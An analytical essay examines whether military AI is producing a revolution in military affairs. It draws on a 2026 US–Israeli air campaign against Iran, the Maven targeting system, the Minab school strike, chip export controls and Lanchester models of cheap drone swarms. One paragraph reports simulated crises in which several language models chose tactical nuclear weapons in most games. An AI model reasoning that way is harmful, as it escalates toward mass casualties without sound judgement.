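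The count is weak evidence. Xi Jinping had used the word three times at the party congress in October 2022, so Chinese officers had good reason to use it in 2023 whatever they thought of it. Newspaper articles also aren't doctrine that units train to. But the writers are at least looking for a new way to win, and AI is plainly the reason. British and German officers wrote about tanks in much the same way in the 1920s.

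### Organisation

To meet this element, a military must have changed its fighting force itself because of AI. In 2022, Daniels found no such change in either the United States or China.

Ukraine has since made the most striking change. In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces for drones, and Russia later formed its own. This is clearly organisational adaptation, but AI did not cause it. Ukraine created the branch because remotely piloted drones had become central to the war, and would have needed it even if no drone could recognise targets by itself. The branch could still matter for AI later, since autonomous drones will have a service to argue for them, which British naval aviation lacked between the wars.

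China's main reorganisation is also weak evidence of adaptation to AI. In April 2024 it broke up its Strategic Support Force and created separate forces for space, cyberspace and information support. The new Information Support Force runs the networks that military AI would depend on. But networks were central to Chinese doctrine before intelligentization, so the change can be explained without AI.

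In the United States, AI is clearly the cause of the changes, but they are small. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made Maven a permanent budgeted programme and moved it under the Pentagon's AI office, which changes who manages the software but not how anyone fights. The Army has started a course for leaders of robotic units at Fort Benning, and the Air Force plans to fly autonomous aircraft in squadrons alongside human pilots. The twenty-person targeting cell is the nearest thing to a new kind of unit. If every corps headquarters shrank in the same way, AI would clearly meet this element of the test.

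### The air war on Iran in numbers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the first large test of Maven in war. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the operation, counted about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the total for all 38 days at more than 13,000 (Lopez, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, 2026). The first-day figure below comes from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

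| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| Remaining 25 days | About 7,000 | About 280 |
| All 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

Arquilla compares a round figure of 500 targets a day for the opening weeks, which fits the official count, with a military goal of 1,000 an hour. Five hundred a day is about 21 an hour, or one forty-eighth of the goal. The average for the whole campaign is about one seventieth of the goal.

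The comparison is less damning than it looks. Arquilla describes the Army's goal as 1,000 targets hit, but Probasco, who interviewed the soldiers involved, describes it as 1,000 good decisions an hour. Those include decisions to dismiss a target, so a headquarters could meet the goal while striking very little.

CSIS says that the pace settled because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and targeting software can do little about either. It adds that US forces had begun with a long-standing list of targets and probably slowed as they used it up, since people need time to identify and validate new ones. AI should speed up that stage of the work, yet the rate fell there. The existing list also complicates the claim, in CSIS's own guide to Maven, that the software made possible a tenfold increase in first-day targets. Maven may have helped match weapons to targets, but much of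 the first day's list existed before the war.

A fair comparison with 1991 is difficult. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), from a group that monitors civilian harm, says that the Gulf War air campaign opened with strikes on 150 separate targets, so the first day in Iran was roughly seven times as large. The usual figure for the whole 1991 campaign is more than 100,000 sorties in 43 days, or over 2,300 a day. But a sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and many of those flights carried fuel or escorted bombers, so the figure can't be compared with 340 targets a day. Most bombs in 1991 were also unguided, so an aircraft today can hit more targets per flight even without AI.

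Airwars has a better baseline, which is that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023. Israel averaged about 478 a day in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, reportedly with heavy use of AI to generate targets. AI is probably part of the reason for the increase.

### Minab

A tally of targets struck counts a school the same as a missile launcher. On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It killed at least 156 people, including 120 children, according to *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

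Early accounts of the strike on an Iranian primary school blamed human error rather than AI. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites officials who said this, though he considered AI's role unclear. The Pentagon investigators' findings, which American media reported in September, were more mixed. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. The school's site had once been military, but satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some CENTCOM staff expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws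 in the intelligence.

On this account, people, not AI, mistook a school for a barracks. Some had the right information but their organisation lost it, and others then trusted the software to make a check that nobody had made. Krepinevich found much the same problem in the Gulf War. Faster targeting makes it worse because it leaves less time to check a recent photograph.

### What the strikes achieved

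The campaign's three stated military objectives, which Caine listed in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), were for US forces to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy, and the industry that could rebuild them. On 8 April, after the ceasefire, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared every objective achieved and said that Iran could no longer build missiles or drones. Caine reported that more than 90 per cent of Iran's regular fleet had been sunk.

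The naval claim may well be true, but the industrial one looks doubtful. By October Western officials were saying that Iran had rebuilt missile and drone factories and was well stocked with missiles, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*. The White House disputes this.

The political results were worse. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, reported that American and Iranian officials announced a preliminary deal in June to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. By early July the deal was close to collapse. Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, reported that in late August Iran was still disrupting the strait and the dispute over its nuclear programme remained unresolved.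 Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, went further, saying that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace.

In the war, US forces struck targets at a remarkable rate, but the damage to Iranian industry apparently lasted months, when Hegseth had implied far longer, and the strait stayed in dispute. It would be unfair to blame Maven for the limited lasting damage and political results, since no targeting system can choose sensible war aims. Still, only the strike rate is evidence of a large gain, and it measures output rather than effectiveness.

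### Daniels's signposts

Daniels also listed developments that would make an AI revolution more likely, some in the technology and others in what governments do with it.

| Signpost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advances in computing hardware | Passed. Small onboard computers can guide a drone's final attack |
| Learning methods that need less computing power | Unclear. Running a trained model on a drone is cheap, but that says little about the cost of training one |
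| AI that can explain itself well enough for troops to trust it | Not passed. At Minab some staff trusted Maven without understanding what it checked |
| Dependable testing, and formal cases that a system is safe to use | Not passed when Kuntz wrote in 2025, and Minab is hardly reassuring |
| Doctrine on AI that shapes training and forces | Partly passed. The US Air Force has a doctrine note and the Army a course, but neither contains a new way of fighting |

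The hardware has changed faster than the institutions, as Krepinevich's history suggests it would. The signpost on trust may need rewording, though, because Daniels assumed that armies would hold off on using opaque systems until someone could explain them, and American commanders used them anyway.

### Completion, beginning or break

In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels thought that AI would probably, in the near term, help complete an older revolution, the reconnaissance-strike RMA, before it started a new one. The Iran war fits this view very well, because Maven speeds up the work the Soviet theorists had in mind and addresses the information problems Krepinevich found in the Gulf War.

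A second reading is that AI is a new RMA at an early stage. Arquilla sees the war in Ukraine this way. He thinks drones there that finish their attacks on their own point to swarms that need no radio link and strike from every direction at once. Krepinevich is closer to this reading than to Daniels's. In *The Origins of Victory* (2023), he treated precision warfare as a maturing revolution that rivals now share, and he expected another to follow, driven by several technologies including AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. If he is right, "the AI revolution" may be too narrow a name, as "the railway revolution" would be for nineteenth-century land warfare.

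The claim that military AI is at an early stage of a revolution is hard to disprove, because any missing concept or organisation can be taken as proof of how early it is. It can be tested only if its supporters say what they expect to see and by when. Swarms that take and hold an area against a capable enemy, under officers trained to command them, would be good evidence for it. If autonomous drones are still flying the same missions as remotely piloted ones in ten years, the claim was probably wrong. Wirtz regards the drones as a continuation of the Soviet theorists' revolution.

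AI might break Krepinevich's pattern. In all ten of his cases, people had to work out what the new weapons were for, and this often took decades. Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, argued in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) that AI differs from earlier military technologies because it changes who makes the decisions. If AI can also invent and test operational concepts, the delay between a technology and its best use could shrink. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general and the author of *War Transformed* (2022), reserves that creative work for humans.

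Some evidence supports Payne's side. In 2020 an AI called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, after practising against itself and other programs for the equivalent of about twelve years. One of the articles Takagi read predicted that AI could learn to fight wars in the same way, without any human examples. But a dogfight has fixed rules and an obvious winner. Nobody has a simulator that can reliably predict whether a new way of fighting would defeat China or the United States, and an AI trained in a bad simulator would learn tactics that suit the simulator rather than a real war.

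According to Arquilla, Payne later ran 21 simulated crises with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Arquilla attributes this to the models' lack of moral abhorrence, though the design of the games may also have contributed. The games tested decisions in a crisis rather than the invention of operational concepts, but they suggest that an AI can act as a strategist without having reliable judgement.

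In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, an American scholar of military innovation, questions the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive all at once and immediately solve problems that armies have failed to solve for years.

Even if Payne is right, new concepts are only one of the four elements. Britain had new concepts for armored warfare between the wars but did not build a panzer force. If an AI quickly designed a much better kind of force, adopting it would still require generals willing to disband the old one.

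## Using the seven lessons to forecast competition over military AI

The seven lessons Krepinevich drew from his cases are worth testing even if one doubts that AI is producing an RMA, because rival armed forces are buying AI and copying each other either way. The table lists each lesson with examples from his essay in The National Interest.

| | Lesson | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technology only makes a revolution possible; the gain comes from new concepts and organisations | France, 1940 |
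| 2 | A leader's advantage lasts less and less time | HMS *Dreadnought* |
| 3 | States can specialise instead of competing in everything | Japan in naval aviation, Britain in strategic bombing |
| 4 | Armed forces can accept a revolution without a war to confirm it | Steel battleships, nuclear weapons |
| 5 | Most militaries recognise a rival's advantage quickly, but some don't | The French army after the Polish campaign |
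| 6 | The technology often comes from civilian industry, and a weaker economy can still compete | Church-bell casting, railways; Japan, the Soviet Union |
| 7 | Costs need not jump | Medieval infantry, nuclear weapons |

Four points are most relevant to a race between the United States and China: leads are short, civilian industry supplies the technology, specialists and poorer states can compete, and costs don't necessarily jump. Krepinevich based each on a handful of cases, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting what will happen.

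### How long a lead lasts

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first battleship armed only with big guns, and made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Germany soon began building dreadnoughts too, and by 1910 it had partly offset the British advantage. Krepinevich treats those four years as a fleeting lead, but they alarmed Admiral Tirpitz, who directed the German naval build-up, because war might have come in 1908. Even a short lead can be decisive if war comes while it lasts, as when Germany defeated France in 1940.

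Early leaders can also fall behind. France pioneered steam warships and seagoing ironclads in the 1840s and 1850s, but Britain overtook it because Britain was richer, borrowed more easily and could concentrate its money on a navy. France also did much of the early work on submarines, but Germany made the most devastating use of them.

The American lead in AI models is much shorter than Britain's was in battleships. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The group also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Any army with enough computers can therefore get fairly close to the frontier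 without training a model.

Other measures make the gap look tiny, but they are harder to interpret than a lag in months, which can be compared with the *Dreadnought* case. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena turns users' votes into ratings like those of chess players, so adding a thousand points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing how often one model beats another.

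Even so, a country can lead in AI models without leading in their military use. Horowitz told ChinaTalk he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while the US government was slow to adopt them, and that China might arrive later but adopt faster. If an American model were seven months ahead, but US forces took a year to put it into service and Chinese forces took only three months with theirs, China would have the equivalent in use two months earlier. The adoption times are invented, but they show how easily bureaucracy could erase the lead. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and counts eight bottlenecks that the Pentagon has to get through.

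Someone who compares only AI models today could miss a Chinese or American advantage, much as someone who counted only tanks in 1939 would have missed Germany's.

### Civilian technology and the power to restrict it

Krepinevich warned in 1994 that the United States' power to restrict the new information technologies, as it had tried to restrict nuclear fission and missiles, "may be marginal at best", because many earlier military technologies had also depended on civilian industry. The craftsmen who first cast cannon had learned their trade by casting church bells, and railways, the telegraph, cars and aircraft had civilian origins or large civilian industries behind them.

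Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gave a reason to expect the same of AI. He argued that AI is much more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than like a missile, submarine or tank. It is a general-purpose technology that spreads through many uses over decades and is not itself a weapon. The same basic technique can label holiday photographs and find vehicles in drone video.

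Who gains depends on where the militarily useful advances come from. If they come from commercial firms, they should spread quickly, and the first army to use them will not stay ahead for long. If they come from closed military research, or need computing that only the richest states can afford, Horowitz expected larger gains for whoever moves first. He also stressed that adopting AI requires difficult organisational change. For example, an air force run by fighter pilots may find it very hard to put uncrewed aircraft at the centre of its plans, even if it can easily buy them.

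Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, scholars of technology and international politics, took the comparison with electricity further in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argued that general-purpose technologies change military effectiveness broadly but late, partly by making the whole economy more productive, and that they favor militaries that can draw on a strong domestic industry in the technology. This advantage can exist even if AI spreads rapidly, because two countries with the same model can differ greatly in how many engineers, factories and power stations they have to support its use. The argument suggests that a small state's early success with AI weapons may be a poor guide to who gains most in the end.

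The United States has been testing Krepinevich's warning since 2022, when it began to ban exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese laboratories got round the ban partly by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

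The US government is also trying to stop distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Elbaum argues that distillation makes chip controls insufficient, because a laboratory that can imitate an American model needs much less computing power. He says, for example, that Stanford researchers spent $600 to reproduce the behaviour of Meta's Llama in 2023, while Llama had cost $82,000 to train.

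That example is misleading because the $600 didn't cover the expensive stage, which was training Llama. The Stanford team started with Llama and spent the money teaching it to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model. Distillation lets a laboratory do more with its chips, but the laboratory still needs a good model to start from, and many chips to train one.

The evidence on whether restrictions work is mixed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), reported one US official's view that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year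 or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. So computing power does seem to be a constraint. The narrowing gap doesn't prove that the chip controls failed, since nobody knows how small it would have been without them.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models may lag American ones by up to nine months. A lag of that length would be a success for the controls, but Epoch AI's range since 2023 already extends to 14 months. American power to restrict access to frontier models therefore appears more than marginal, though it delays China only by months.

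A rule about data centres will probably do little to stop forces from building AI-enabled drones. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes forces that assemble these drones from commercial components and guide them with relatively simple models.

### Specialists and poorer rivals

Between the wars Japan's economy produced less than a fifth of American output, and perhaps closer to a tenth, yet its navy built a first-rate carrier force and used it to devastating effect in the early months of the Pacific war. Japan could do this because it concentrated on naval aviation and amphibious landings. Germany concentrated on armoured warfare and Britain on bombers and air defence, and only the United States could afford to compete in nearly every area.

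Japan eventually fell behind a richer and equally determined opponent. Krepinevich says the same of the Soviet Union, which built a nuclear force to rival America's from a much smaller economy. This pattern is less reassuring about China, whose economy is much larger relative to America's than Japan's was.

AI may help poorer forces most where it replaces training. Muskets were attractive partly because recruits needed much less practice with them than archers needed with bows. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 per cent of the time and average ones perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch were hitting more than 80 per cent of the time, and their operators needed about thirty minutes' training. The 80 per cent figure seems to come from the organisations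 building the systems, so it may be too high, but even half that rate would be at least double an average pilot's.

A poorer rival can also decline the contest. Iran had nothing like Maven and still disrupted the Strait of Hormuz for months.

### Cheap aircraft and expensive models

Krepinevich accepted that most military revolutions had made war more expensive. By 1442, for example, the French government was spending over twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment. His exceptions were fourteenth-century infantry, who cost less than the knights they replaced, and nuclear weapons, which offered enormous destructive power for comparatively little money.

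AI fits both patterns because it costs far more to develop than to use. Elbaum estimates that the computing needed to train a frontier model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The drones in *The LLM Mirage* cost thousands and can destroy equipment worth millions. Civilian investors also pay much of the cost of development. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $100 billion for private American investment in AI in 2024. The Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025.

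Crewed fighters have become steadily more expensive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes the US Air Force's response, a programme to field thousands of cheaper autonomous aircraft. In RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine whether numbers can make up for quality, along with three other competitions: hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

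ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, an account of the RAND study, illustrates the first with an imaginary air battle. One side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as good as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper ones. The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, from a set of equations that date back to the First World War, in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

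- 300 excellent aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- 950 cheaper aircraft: 1 × 950² = 902,500

On RAND's estimates, the cheaper force would win if both sides had the same budget. A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through. A force therefore needs only three times as many aircraft to offset a ninefold disadvantage in quality. RAND took nine to one, the estimated advantage of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51 in 1945, as about the best that either side could hope for against a capable enemy. It also estimated that 4.7 robotic fighters could be bought for the price of one crewed Chinese J-20, which would be enough to offset a quality advantage of about 22 to one.

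The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) explains that the square law applies when both sides can aim their fire or concentrate their forces. If the battle is a series of one-on-one duels, strength is quality multiplied by numbers. The table covers both cases and a third in which the cheaper aircraft arrive in two equal waves.

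| Assumption | Excellent force | Cheaper force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, all 950 arrive together | 810,000 | 902,500 | Cheaper force wins with about 304 left |
| Square law, two waves of 475 | 810,000 | 225,625 per wave | Excellent force wins with about 200 left |
| One-on-one duels | 2,700 | 950 | Excellent force wins with about 194 left |

A commander who splits the cheaper force in half turns a victory into a heavy defeat, so a large, cheap force is not enough on its own. Getting 950 aircraft to the same place at the same time, from bases within range and under jamming, takes an operational concept and an organisation that can carry it out.

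*Characterising the Difference between Complex Adaptive and Conventional Combat Models* also objects that Lanchester's equations assume steady losses throughout a battle. The outcome of the carrier battle it discusses depended most on which side caught the other's carriers unprepared.

AI such as Maven helps the side searching for targets, but AI can also help the side that is hiding, by coordinating decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. In its work on hiding and finding, RAND expects the hider to stay competitive, partly because combining information from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This is weaker support than it sounds, since an NP-hard problem can still be manageable in most cases. The stronger point is that no computer can analyse information it doesn't have. If RAND is right, deception is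 a natural speciality for a poorer state.

The same limit on information led RAND to favour mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Forward units know things that headquarters doesn't, however good its software is. RAND also thought AI might eventually help cyber defenders by producing code with fewer flaws, although the AI tools would become targets too.

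### If there is no time to copy

Short leads and niche competitors matter only if rivals have time to copy or counter an advantage. A sudden enough advance in AI might not give them that time.

Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases and one in between. In the gradual case, AI improves steadily as developers spend more on it. In the abrupt case, its abilities jump at some threshold, and a small lead in reaching it could be decisive. In the intermediate case, AI is "spiky", meaning extraordinary in a few areas such as cyber security. To illustrate acceleration, they imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, and navies might be able to find submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. Military planners might then have to replace a nuclear deterrent within ten years, which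 they are not used to doing.

If a country is permanently behind, it can either attack its rival's AI programme or wait. In the gradual case, attacking is worse than waiting, since the country can live with being somewhat behind. In the abrupt case, it may come to fear the rival's future advantage more than a war now. Pruet and colleagues add that the abilities of frontier models have tended to improve together, so the first developer past one threshold may be first past many. If that continues, specialising would protect a weaker country less than it protected Japan.

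Horowitz doubts that this would lead to a surprise attack. In the ChinaTalk interview he pointed out that the attacker would have to believe that AI has a finish line with a sudden jump in power behind it, that coming second is worthless, and that its spies can tell it what to hit and when. It would also need to be almost certain that the rival's AI would neutralize the attacker's nuclear deterrent. A leader with even slight doubts would probably try to catch up instead. This is a good argument against expecting a pre-emptive war, but a weaker one against the possibility of an abrupt advantage. A country could fail to see the jump coming, stay at peace, and still lose its chance to respond.

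Of Krepinevich's cases, the atomic bomb comes closest to an abrupt advantage. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Germany took about as long to offset part of the *Dreadnought* advantage. The Soviet Union had time to copy the bomb partly because the United States didn't go to war to stop it.

Since 2023, Chinese developers have followed each American advance in AI within 14 months, and no advance has yet given its owner a decisive military advantage. This favours the gradual case for now, but it is weak evidence about a threshold that may not have been reached yet.
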